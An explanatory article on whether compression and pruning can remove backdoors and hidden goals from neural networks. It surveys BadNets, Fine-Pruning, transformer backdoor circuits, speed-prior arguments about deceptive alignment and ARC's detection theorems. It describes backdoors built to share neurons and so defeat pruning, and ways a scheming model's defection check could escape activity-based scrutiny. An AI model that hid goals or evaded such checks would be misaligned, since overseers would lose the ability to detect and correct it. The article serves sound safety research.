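# Pruning and compression as tests of whether hidden goals occupy separate network capacity

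## What the tests ask and the terms they use

A neural network can carry a behavior that it does not show in ordinary use. Somebody may have planted the behavior during training, or training may have produced it by accident. Compression, which reduces a trained network's size or the resources needed to run it, can help test where the behavior is stored. If the hidden behavior uses capacity that the intended task does not need, compression should remove it and leave the task intact. Compression should damage both if they depend on the same parts of the network.

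Most experiments on this question use a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone deliberately plants and that appears when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. The question matters for AI safety mainly because a model could have a hidden goal, meaning that it pursues one aim while behaving as if it had the intended one. Researchers use backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals because they know the trigger and can count how often it works.

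Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To the training images they added copies with a small sticker on the sign, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and labeled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images the resulting network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for one trained only on ordinary images. It labeled stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

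An attacker who could choose the architecture would run two networks side by side, one to classify the sign and one to detect the sticker, and add a final layer that overrides the classifier when the sticker appears. Gu and colleagues describe this design but don't use it, because in their scenario the customer fixes the architecture and the attacker controls only the numbers inside the network. The sticker detector therefore has to fit into the existing network. In their traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, all in the last of the layers that extract features from the image. The extra behavior is still only partly separate, because these neurons only register the sticker, and the later layers that turn features into a label also handle every ordinary sign.

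### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs:

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

Here a_i is the list of outputs, or activations, of layer i, w_i holds its weights, b_i holds its biases, and φ is the function applied to each sum. The backdoor experiments of the 2010s mostly used a φ that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, and the designer chooses the number of layers and neurons. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron dormant when its output is zero. Its method ranks neurons by average activation, so in practice "dormant" also covers neurons that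 ordinary inputs barely activate.

Language models are mostly transformers, which have a further kind of part. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a running sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer makes two additions to it. One comes from attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another's. The other comes from an MLP, a block of neurons of the kind just described. In the notation of the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the stream after layer ℓ is

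h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Because the parts only add to the sum, an experimenter can delete one head or one neuron and the rest of the model still runs. The sum also makes it harder to define a separate part. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues point out that different heads can write into subspaces that do not overlap. Two signals can then pass through the stream without disturbing each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. So a hidden behavior might share every one of its neurons with ordinary behavior and still have its own direction in the stream, and an experiment that deletes whole neurons would miss that direction. "Shared machinery" below means neurons, heads or directions that serve both hidden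 and ordinary behavior.

### Why a standard network has no time to save

Part of the interest in compression comes from the speed prior, a preference for solutions that need less computation. On a disputed argument, this preference would disfavor hidden goals. It can't act directly on a standard network, because a neuron that outputs zero requires the same multiplications as one that outputs a large number. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) notes that transformers spread their computation uniformly over the input, and *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) adds that easy and hard tokens therefore pass through the same number of layers. Similarly, a backdoored sign classifier and an honest one with the same architecture take equally long to classify a stop sign.

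Pressure to save computation can still affect a hidden behavior less directly. An engineer can give the network fewer layers or neurons. Training can include a penalty that favors sparsity, meaning that most weights or activations are zero. The intended task can also be hard enough to compete with the hidden behavior for capacity, which is what a network of a given size can store and compute. Spare capacity is whatever part of it the intended task does not need.

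Some models vary their computation. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering runs another pass through the network for each extra token. Raposo and colleagues built transformers in which only a fixed number of tokens go through the full computation at a given layer, and the network selects which ones. Total computation stays fixed, so a hidden behavior would have to compete for those places. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly and can learn when to stop. In such a model, a penalty on running time could directly penalize a hidden behavior if the behavior needs extra loops.

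### Three hypotheses

The *separate parts* hypothesis holds that a hidden behavior has its own neurons or attention heads, in the network's spare capacity. Liu and colleagues infer spare capacity from the success of backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to misbehave on triggered inputs and loses almost no performance on clean ones. In a related result, *SafeSeek* (2026) isolates a backdoor circuit (a set of parts that together produce a behavior) in two language models. The circuit reproduces the whole attack with under 7% of the components.

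*Full sharing* is the opposite case, in which the same neurons do both jobs and only their pattern or strength of activity differs. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately build a backdoored network in which clean and triggered inputs activate the same small set of neurons. Such a backdoor might work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by activating a neuron more strongly than clean inputs do.

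In the remaining possibility, a *detector feeding shared machinery*, a few parts recognize the trigger and pass a signal to parts that the model uses anyway. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces something close to this in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in early layers assemble the trigger, the signal crosses the middle layers in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French words, much as it does for natural French text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads most responsive to the trigger overlap with those that encode the output language. The paper leaves open whether harmful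 backdoors work the same way.

Compression should have different effects under each hypothesis. If the hidden behavior uses separate parts of the network, compression that reaches those parts can remove it without harming ordinary behavior. If the two behaviors share all their parts, they should decline together. If a detector triggers the hidden behavior, the result depends on where compression does damage. Losing the detector ends the hidden behavior with little harm to ordinary behavior, while damage to later parts harms both.

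### Ways to compress, and how to score the result

Pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers from a trained network. Quantization keeps all the parts but stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits allow only sixteen values, so if those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 is rounded to 0.4. Pruning can target particular neurons, while quantization slightly changes nearly every weight. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original network, the teacher, without copying its weights. A student trained without any triggered inputs can learn the backdoor only if the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs contain some trace of it.

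The usual score for a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. For attacks meant to cause any error rather than a particular wrong answer, Liu and colleagues use 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean inputs.

Hidden and ordinary behavior start from different scores, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Retention is the share of a behavior that survives compression:

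retention = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

The floor is what a network without the behavior would score. For an ordinary task it is chance, and for a backdoor it is the rate at which the backdoor behavior appears without the trigger. If a classifier with ten equally common classes falls from 90% to 70% accuracy, chance is 10% and ordinary retention is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 75%. If its attack success rate falls from 95% to 20%, and it gives the attacker's answer to 5% of untriggered inputs both before and after compression, hidden retention is (20 − 5)/(95 − 5), or about 17%. Kulumba and colleagues use a formula of the same form to score how much of the switch to French returns when they restore a single component. A badly damaged network may give the attacker's answer to everything, so a high attack success rate after compression is little evidence that the backdoor survived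 unless the untriggered rate has stayed low.

The following sections compare hidden retention with ordinary retention in each experiment. A hidden behavior is separable if some way of removing parts of the network brings its retention close to zero while ordinary retention stays close to 100%.

### A layer of ten neurons

An invented layer of ten neurons illustrates the measure. Every neuron that serves a behavior contributes equally to it, so a behavior that loses half its neurons has 50% retention. With separate parts, seven neurons do the ordinary task and three produce the backdoor behavior. With full sharing, all ten do both. In the detector case, one neuron recognizes the trigger, and the other nine do the ordinary task and also produce the backdoor's output whenever the detector fires.

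An experimenter who does not know the trigger removes three neurons and then three more, either starting with those least active on ordinary inputs or picking at random. Each table cell gives hidden retention followed by ordinary retention. The random columns are averages over all possible picks.

| Hypothesis | 3 removed, least active first | 6 removed, least active first | 3 removed at random | 6 removed at random |
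|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 0% / 100% | 0% / 57% | 70% / 70% | 40% / 40% |
| Full sharing | 70% / 70% | 40% / 40% | 70% / 70% | 40% / 40% |
| Detector feeding shared machinery | 0% / 78% | 0% / 44% | 47% / 70% | 13% / 40% |

Under random removal, separate parts and full sharing give identical averages, though individual trials vary more with separate parts, since three random removals can take out all of the backdoor or none of it. A test's ability to distinguish the two therefore depends mostly on the order of removal. Order also matters for ordinary abilities. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam (2026) pruned models specialized for mathematics and code and kept more accuracy by removing the neurons that contributed least to the task than by removing neurons at random.

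Removing the least active neurons first does not distinguish separate parts from a detector. It reduces the backdoor to zero in both cases, and the ordinary scores differ only because the example has three backdoor neurons in one case and one in the other. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to deliberately remove ordinary neurons. With separate parts, removing three ordinary neurons leaves the backdoor at 100% and the ordinary task at 57%. With a detector, removing three shared neurons lowers both to 67%.

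Real networks lose ability less evenly than this. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate dropped sharply once enough neurons had been pruned. A pair of retention figures taken at only one level of pruning can therefore be misleading.

### Cheap removal does not prove spare capacity

Removing a backdoor by pruning, with almost no loss in task performance, doesn't show that the backdoor occupied capacity the task did not need. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) used pruning to remove a useful ability, writing code. They scored each neuron by its average activity on code divided by its average activity on general text, removed the highest-scoring 2%, recomputed the scores and repeated. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting code fell by around 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%.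 Removing about 80% of the coding ability lowered accuracy on general text by 20%. Coding is partly separable in that model because some neurons specialize in it, but those neurons supported an ability that training had rewarded.

Self-repair is another reason for caution. When researchers delete one component of a language model, later components often make up part of the loss, so the drop in score understates the deleted component's contribution. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these later components were already opposing the deleted component's signal, and that deletion releases this opposition rather than switching them on. In four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal removed, and most of the 68 opposed that signal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) documents backup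 components that become important only after the primary ones are gone. A pruned network can therefore keep its ordinary score even if the lost neurons had been in use, and a backdoor with backups could survive the loss of its main parts.

The result is also ambiguous when removing one ability damages others, because the experimenter may have pruned the wrong kind of unit. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, performance fell by up to 59.6 percentage points more on code than on general text. When they pruned neurons inside the attention heads, the largest gap was 28.4 points. Coding therefore looked about twice as separable in the same model when they pruned MLP neurons.

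Showing that a behavior used spare capacity requires a different experiment, which varies the network's capacity and checks whether that behavior and the main task interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues' attack includes a rough version of this experiment. The attacker prunes an honestly trained network, retrains what is left on poisoned data, and restores a neuron whenever the smaller network cannot learn both the task and the backdoor.

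## Arguments about whether a hidden goal needs its own computation

A model that pursues one goal by pretending to have another has more to work out than a model that simply pursues the intended goal. It has to conclude that pretending will help it reach its own goal, and notice when to stop. If this takes extra computation, pressure to use less computation should favor honest models, and compression might remove the extra parts. Researchers disagree about how much extra computation it takes, and they have argued the point more in essays than in proofs.

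Researchers usually call a model with this kind of hidden goal deceptively aligned, or a schemer. *Deceptive Alignment*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how one could arise. The model learns what its training rewards and learns that training will modify it if it scores poorly, so it scores well to protect a different goal.

### The extra work of pretending

Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could have a hidden goal. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of zeros and ones. Christiano suspected that it could not. On this view, a circuit with a hidden goal includes extra computation to determine whether it should predict well. Removing that computation and always predicting well would give a smaller circuit that still solves the problem and could not later switch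 to predicting badly.

A smaller honest network might exist but be hard to extract, because the parts of a computation can be tangled together. In the extreme case, somebody could scramble the circuit cryptographically. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure could then turn the dishonest circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. Pruning is a procedure of this kind, so it couldn't produce the honest network from the dishonest one.

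Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, divides the extra work into three parts. The model has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It has to check whether a chance to escape human control has arrived, even though people may set traps that look like chances. It also has to cover up any sabotage it commits in the meantime, such as putting flaws in code it writes. Carlsmith thinks reaching the initial conclusion probably takes little computation. Checking seems to take more, at least under close monitoring, and he compares it to timing a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into attempting one. A model could also store the conclusion "do well in training", but it may have to repeat the check many times.

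The form of the pressure to save computation also matters. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, compares a limit on the computation available for any one task with a penalty on average computation. If the hardest tasks need the whole allowance and easy ones need half, a limit leaves half the allowance free on every easy task, and a model could use it for scheming. A penalty on the average discourages this because it penalizes the extra computation. Colognese adds that memory should weaken this effect, while checks for deception should strengthen it, since a deceptive model has to use computation to evade them.

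### One honest design and two deceptive ones

The anonymous post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It considers whether training would favor a deceptive program over an honest one that performs equally well, setting aside the case in which a model picks up a wrong goal early in training and then protects it. The post treats a trained network as a short program and assumes that training breaks the tie by favoring programs with short descriptions and programs that take few steps.

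The honest program stores the intended goal, or a stand-in that matches it in training, and pursues it. The fast deceptive program stores the intended goal, a simple goal of its own, and a test for whether training has ended. The test might check whether the input contains the factors of a huge number that nobody could factor when the post appeared, so nothing in training could set it off. The slow deceptive program stores only its own simple goal. On every input, it reasons that it must pass training to reach the outside world, works out what training currently rewards, and does that.

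All three use the same planner and the same knowledge of the world, so those costs cancel. The remaining costs are as follows.

| Design | What it stores | What it computes on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The intended goal | Looks up the intended goal |
| Fast deceptive | The intended goal, a simple goal and the test | Looks up the intended goal and runs the test |
| Slow deceptive | A simple goal and a way to combine the current task with the outside world | Combines the two, plans for the outside world and works out the intended goal |

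The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, though only slightly, so neither preference favors it. The slow one takes more time but may have a shorter description. Write c for description length and t for time:

description saved = c(intended goal) − c(simple goal) − c(combining)

time added = t(combining) + t(outside planning) + t(working out the goal) − t(looking up the goal)

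Let g be the number of extra steps that offsets a saving of one unit of description during training. Training selects the slow deceptive program over the honest one if g times the description saved exceeds the number of steps added. Suppose the deceptive program saves 80 units and adds 500 steps (both numbers are invented). At g = 5 the saving is worth 400 steps, so training selects the honest program, but at g = 10 it is worth 800, so training selects the deceptive one.

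Nobody has measured g. The author guesses that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to go through several wrong candidates first. Chess programs offer some support, since a few years of better heuristics have improved them as much as an exponential increase in computing power would. The author admits that the intuition is vague. The author suggests letting the network run only a few times per action, training it, and allowing more runs only if it performs badly, so that the honest program succeeds before the slow deceptive one has enough time. This fails if the model keeps a memory across training episodes, because it could then do the reasoning once and reuse the result. Too strong a preference for speed also produces a lookup table of training answers, which is useless on new inputs.

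Several commenters objected, one of whom doubted that training produces a general planner with a separate slot for the goal. The author replied that heuristics tied to a particular goal would take up more space, so a second goal would need more capacity. Even if the author is right, the objection matters for compression, because pruning has no compact part to remove if the goal is spread through the planner's heuristics.

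Another commenter argued that a capable model works out what people want as part of doing the task, so the slow deceptive program takes almost no extra time. The author answered that an honest program could use the same shortcut, and that "find out what they want and do it" is shorter than the same instruction with a private motive added. The commenter came to think that deception makes a program either slower or more complex.

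The author conceded that the argument doesn't apply to one case. A model trained to guard diamonds may learn that people judge it through cameras, and fool the cameras. It has the wrong goal, but it isn't using good behavior to serve a second, secret one.

### Speed costs and complexity costs

Carlsmith similarly counts the extra reasoning as a speed disadvantage of scheming, and a complicated goal as a complexity disadvantage of honesty, since a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. He warns that this division between speed and complexity is rough, because the weights also have to encode the extra reasoning.

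He then estimates the size of both effects. He assumes that a network of 1,000 layers performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input and that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, or around 0.1% of the computation. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. For the simpler goal to have the advantage, saving 0.0001% of the parameters would have to outweigh using an extra 0.1% of the computation, and he sees no reason to expect that.

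Carlsmith points out obvious gaps in the estimate. The ten steps might run in parallel with useful work, and a model with memory wouldn't need to repeat them. He also suspects that both differences are small enough to be outweighed by noise in training, such as the choice of when to stop.

For compression, the size of these numbers matters more than which is larger. A millionth of a trillion-parameter network is a million parameters. Pruning experiments that remove whole percentages of a network can't isolate something that small by size alone, so researchers need another way to identify it, such as its inactivity. Pressure to reduce the network's total size might never affect it.

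### Whether the smallest circuit would be honest

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) responded to Christiano's question by arguing that even the smallest circuit could be deceptive. For a large and varied set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", the smallest circuit might be one that learns by searching for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs that policy. The pressure to be small applies to the outer circuit and not to the policy it finds. A quick search may still find a simple policy, and Hubinger thinks simple policies for hard tasks are likely to be deceptive.

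His proof combines all the tasks into a single problem whose starting state determines which task the circuit must perform. A circuit reaches the required score on this joint problem exactly when its average score over the separate tasks reaches it, so the same circuit is smallest for both. If that circuit's search finds a deceptive policy for even one task, the smallest circuit for the joint problem runs that policy.

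One commenter noticed that this proof doesn't use any property of deception, or even the assumption that the circuit searches. Any other property would pass from the set of tasks to the joint problem in the same way. The conclusion depends on the premise that a smallest circuit would search at all and would sometimes find something deceptive. Another commenter disputed that premise, arguing that people use machine learning because they can't write the solution down, but a smallest circuit is the best one that exists, whether or not anybody could find it, so it should contain the finished policy and no search. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. With enough such functions, a method that follows the slope downhill should beat a table of answers, particularly in a circuit, where every table entry needs gates. The commenter agreed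 about the table but still expected good direct heuristics to beat a search.

What these arguments imply for trained networks is also unclear. Training adjusts only the weights of a fixed network and never compares circuits of different sizes, so nothing makes it arrive at the smallest one. Christiano thought his question had little importance in its own right, because nearly all realistic training strongly favors simplicity. The survey *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that definitions of speed for abstract programs may not map directly onto neural networks. Hubinger's counterexample therefore does not show that a small trained network will be deceptive, nor does Christiano's intuition show that shrinking a network will make it honest.

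### Favoring parts that training has exercised

*Training Trace Priors* proposes a preference for circuits whose parts were all used during training, regardless of total computation. It argues that this would work against deception because a deceptive model needs machinery for defecting, which can't run during training without raising the model's error and exposing the deception.

The simplest version records the output of every gate in a Boolean circuit during training and favors gates that output 0 and 1 equally often. This penalizes many harmless parts. If cats outnumber dogs in the training images, for example, a separate dog recognizer will be inactive most of the time. The author therefore prefers a weaker rule that requires each gate to produce each output at least a fixed number of times. In a neural network, training could strengthen a neuron's outgoing weights the first several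 times the neuron is active and the first several times it is inactive.

The author's main objection is that the deceptive test can move around the network. A network could learn to work like an interpreter, running its own program line by line through repeated blocks of circuitry. If a loop in that program takes longer on some inputs than on others, the line that checks whether training has ended runs in a different block each time. Every block is then used in varied ways, so no gate looks suspicious, even though the check has never returned "yes". This can happen without any plan to evade the penalty.

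A commenter offered a cruder construction, in which a network has two mirror-image halves, one of which is selected at random for each input. Every neuron in one half fires exactly when its partner in the other does not, so each neuron is active half the time whatever the network computes. This doubles the network's size, so a penalty on size would discourage it, but *Training Trace Priors* raises the concern that subtler versions might need only a few extra gates.

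Another commenter suggested weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Nothing offsets this shrinkage for weights that don't help with the task, so they should fall to zero, and ordinary training may already remove some unused weights. The same commenter was more worried that a single circuit might both help with the task and be deceptive, in which case weight decay would not remove it.

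Hidden behavior may not need its own computation. One of the comments imagines a model that has only ever added pairs of single digits, smaller one first, and that correctly answers 12 when given 10 + 2. The model may be applying its usual algorithm to a new kind of input. Deceptive behavior could likewise come from a model applying its usual algorithm in an unusual situation.

### What theory allows a defender to detect

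In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formalized the problem as a game and proved theorems about it. ARC studies backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment.

An attacker chooses a function f, which gives 0 or 1 for every input, and the distribution from which inputs come. Chance then picks the trigger x\* from that distribution. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class of functions, under two conditions:

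P(f\*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*)

The functions f and f\* disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, including the trigger. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with its trigger, each half the time. Given a full description of the function, the defender has to say which pair it is. The trigger must be random because if the attacker could pick it, f and f\* would be interchangeable and the defender could do no better than guess.

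With unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones, and for neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove the positive half with a strategy that closely resembles distillation. The defender takes about 1/(5ε) sample inputs, few enough that with probability at least four-fifths none of them is a point of disagreement, and uses the function's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspect input. After many repetitions with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote contradicts the function's actual answer. With d at one million and ε at one in a billion, the bound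 in the proof puts the chance of losing at about 1.5%.

A defender with limited time can do the same whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. Decision trees allow an even quicker method. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. A change that affects very few inputs therefore has to involve a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in a tree of modest size. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs end 20 or more questions down. The defender only has to check how deep the suspect input goes. This is a provable version of the hunch behind *Training Trace Priors* that rarely used parts deserve suspicion, but it depends on the tree handling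 rare cases in separate leaves.

A backdoor in a general circuit doesn't need its own separate computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can put a backdoor into a circuit of moderate size so that no efficient defender, even given both the circuit and the trigger, can detect it noticeably better than by guessing. The attacker starts from a function whose outputs look random, flips the output at the trigger alone, and scrambles the circuit so that its structure reveals nothing beyond its behavior.

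Finding a backdoor from the weights alone is harder still, because the defender has no suspect input to examine. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who used digital signatures to plant a backdoor in a model. No efficient procedure can distinguish their backdoored model from an ordinary one, even with full access to the weights, so no pruning test can tell for every model whether it is clean. But removing a backdoor doesn't require detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that averaging a model's answers over small random changes to the input can neutralize a backdoor, provided the model is smooth enough. Pruning might also remove an undetectable backdoor, although no theorem guarantees it.

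These worst-case results assume a clever attacker, which ordinary training is not. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but that trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand. In a talk on the same work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggests that watching a model during training may be more productive than inspecting it afterward, because the attacker's construction depends on a secret key and a defender who knew the key could win.

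The positive result applies less well to deceptive models. Its strategy works because the trigger is random and a fresh sample will probably miss it. A deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it defects, and ARC expects that a new model learned from scratch could develop the same problem.

### A goal in use on every input

The game compares two functions only by their outputs, so it leaves out why a model behaves well on ordinary inputs. For compression tests, that reason is the most important difference between a backdoor and a hidden goal.

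A planted backdoor contributes nothing to the model's good behavior. The sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built recognizes a plain stop sign without using its sticker neurons, which activate only when a sticker appears. Similarly, the fast deceptive program uses its hidden goal only after its test succeeds, although the test runs on every input. A search for dormant parts could therefore find the goal.

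The slow deceptive program starts from its hidden goal whenever it produces a good answer, because it does the task only to serve that goal. The neurons that represent the goal would therefore be active even on ordinary inputs, and a method that prunes the least active neurons first would leave them in place. Removing them might also damage ordinary behavior, and an experimenter could easily mistake that damage for the effect of removing neurons that only perform the task.

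Comparing the programs' length and speed makes this more than a remote possibility. On that comparison, training never favors the fast deceptive program, because it is both longer and slower than the honest one. Training can favor the slow deceptive program if it gives enough weight to short descriptions. If this is right, a hidden goal that arises because training favors it is more likely to be the kind that a search for dormant parts would miss. A dormant goal could still arise in other ways, for instance if a model acquired it early in training and kept it.

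The distinction between active and dormant goals is less clear if a model stores its conclusions. Carlsmith notes that once a model has stored "do well in training", training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The goal might also survive without the model using it, in which case it would be dormant.

A hidden goal that is active on every input could still have neurons of its own. To find them, an experimenter would have to rank neurons by their effect on behavior in situations where the hidden and intended goals lead to different actions. An experimenter who doesn't know the hidden goal may not know which situations those are.

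Penalizing average running time has the opposite bias to searching for dormant parts. The penalty works against a goal that the model uses on every input, because that goal adds to the average computation. It would barely affect a dormant backdoor, which adds little computation beyond checking for its trigger.

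## Pruning neurons that ordinary inputs leave inactive

The idea that a backdoor sits in spare capacity comes from work on small image classifiers, whose neurons a researcher can inspect one at a time. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner of the image. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger, and the network's error on ordinary images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

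The early layers of such a network are convolutional, which means they consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to one pattern wherever it occurs. Pruning researchers usually count each filter and its output as one neuron. Some filters in the first layer of the digit network seemed to recognize only the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such first-layer filters in the traffic-sign networks, where the stickers vary in size and angle. They suggested that those networks build a sticker detector over several layers, which would explain why they found sticker neurons only in the last convolutional layer.

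A further experiment gives some idea of how separate the sticker neurons were. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network to classify Swedish signs and left the filters unchanged. The sticker neurons still responded to stickers, and the network scored 62% on stickered signs and 75% on plain ones. They then repeated this with larger weights feeding the sticker neurons. If plain signs did not activate these neurons at all, the larger weights would affect only stickered signs. With weights 20 times larger, accuracy fell to 45% on stickered signs, but it also fell to 68% on plain ones. With weights 100 times larger, accuracy on plain signs was 59%. Plain signs probably activated the sticker neurons slightly, although too little to show in the neurons' average activity.

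### Removing the least active neurons first

A year later Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, now working with Kang Liu, turned the observation into a defense. If backdoor neurons are dormant on ordinary inputs, a defender can find them without knowing the trigger. Engineers were already pruning networks to make them cheaper to run, and they knew that a large share of the neurons could go without hurting accuracy. Liu and colleagues used the following procedure:

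1. Run the network on ordinary inputs that the attacker has not seen, and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs again.
4. Repeat the removal until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, because removing a neuron there affects the network's behavior more than removing one from an earlier layer.

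Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither ordinary nor triggered inputs, which changed neither accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, so the attack success rate fell while accuracy held. Once it reached neurons that the ordinary task used, accuracy began to drop and the procedure stopped.

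Liu and colleagues tried this on three networks with backdoors. A face-recognition network, trained on pictures of 1,283 people, identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network that recognized spoken digits answered with the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign network misclassified signs that had a Post-it note on them, but the attack didn't target a particular wrong answer. After pruning had reduced accuracy by about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

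On speech, pruning retained about 17% of the backdoor and 96% of ordinary-task performance. The traffic-sign figure understates how well the defense worked, because a sticker can confuse even a network that has no backdoor. In the backdoor-free sign network that Gu and colleagues trained, stickers lowered accuracy from 90% to 82%, which would count as an attack success rate of about 9%. Counting only attack success above that 9%, pruning left about 29% of the traffic-sign backdoor. Of the three backdoors, only the sunglasses one fully meets the definition of separable, though the other two come fairly close.

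The backdoors stopped working only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. Most of those neurons had contributed to neither the backdoor nor the ordinary task, so the backdoors were smaller than these figures suggest. But the backdoor neurons were evidently not the least active ones, since pruning reached them late, shortly before the neurons that the ordinary task needed. A defender who stopped at half the layer would have left the backdoors working. Defenders also can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so accuracy on ordinary inputs is their only guide to when to stop.

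The ordinary task needed less than a third of the layer, so these networks clearly had spare capacity. This does not show whether the backdoors needed that capacity.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the task

In response, Liu and colleagues trained versions of the same three backdoors to share neurons with the ordinary task. Ordinary and triggered inputs now activated only about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network, 15% in the speech network and 16% in the face network.

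When the backdoor shared neurons with the ordinary task, accuracy on ordinary inputs was within half a percentage point of the earlier backdoored networks for faces and speech, and about three points lower for traffic signs. The attack success rate was unchanged for faces and speech but fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs.

Pruning by activity now did more harm than good. In the face network, accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail. In the speech network, accuracy and the attack success rate declined together, and reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. In the traffic-sign network, accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high.

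Two of these backdoors outlasted the task whose neurons they shared. One likely reason is that telling more than a thousand people apart depends on fine differences, while the sunglasses backdoor only has to produce one name. A network at 23% accuracy may also give that name to many people without sunglasses, which would inflate the attack success rate.

For each task, the two versions have the same architecture and trigger, and they behave almost identically until someone prunes them. A backdoor can therefore work about as well without neurons of its own, though training often dedicates some to it when the network has room. If pruning the least active neurons fails to remove a backdoor, the defender learns only that the backdoor was not in those neurons.

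### Why retraining should miss a dormant neuron

Another common defense is fine-tuning, which here means training the network a little further on ordinary examples. Liu and colleagues argued that it should fail against backdoors with separate neurons, because of the way training changes weights. Suppose a neuron forms the sum z = w · a + b and outputs φ(z), and a neuron in the next layer multiplies that output by a weight v when forming its own sum s. Training changes w and v in proportion to these derivatives of the error L:

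∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂φ(z) × φ′(z) × a

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂s × φ(z)

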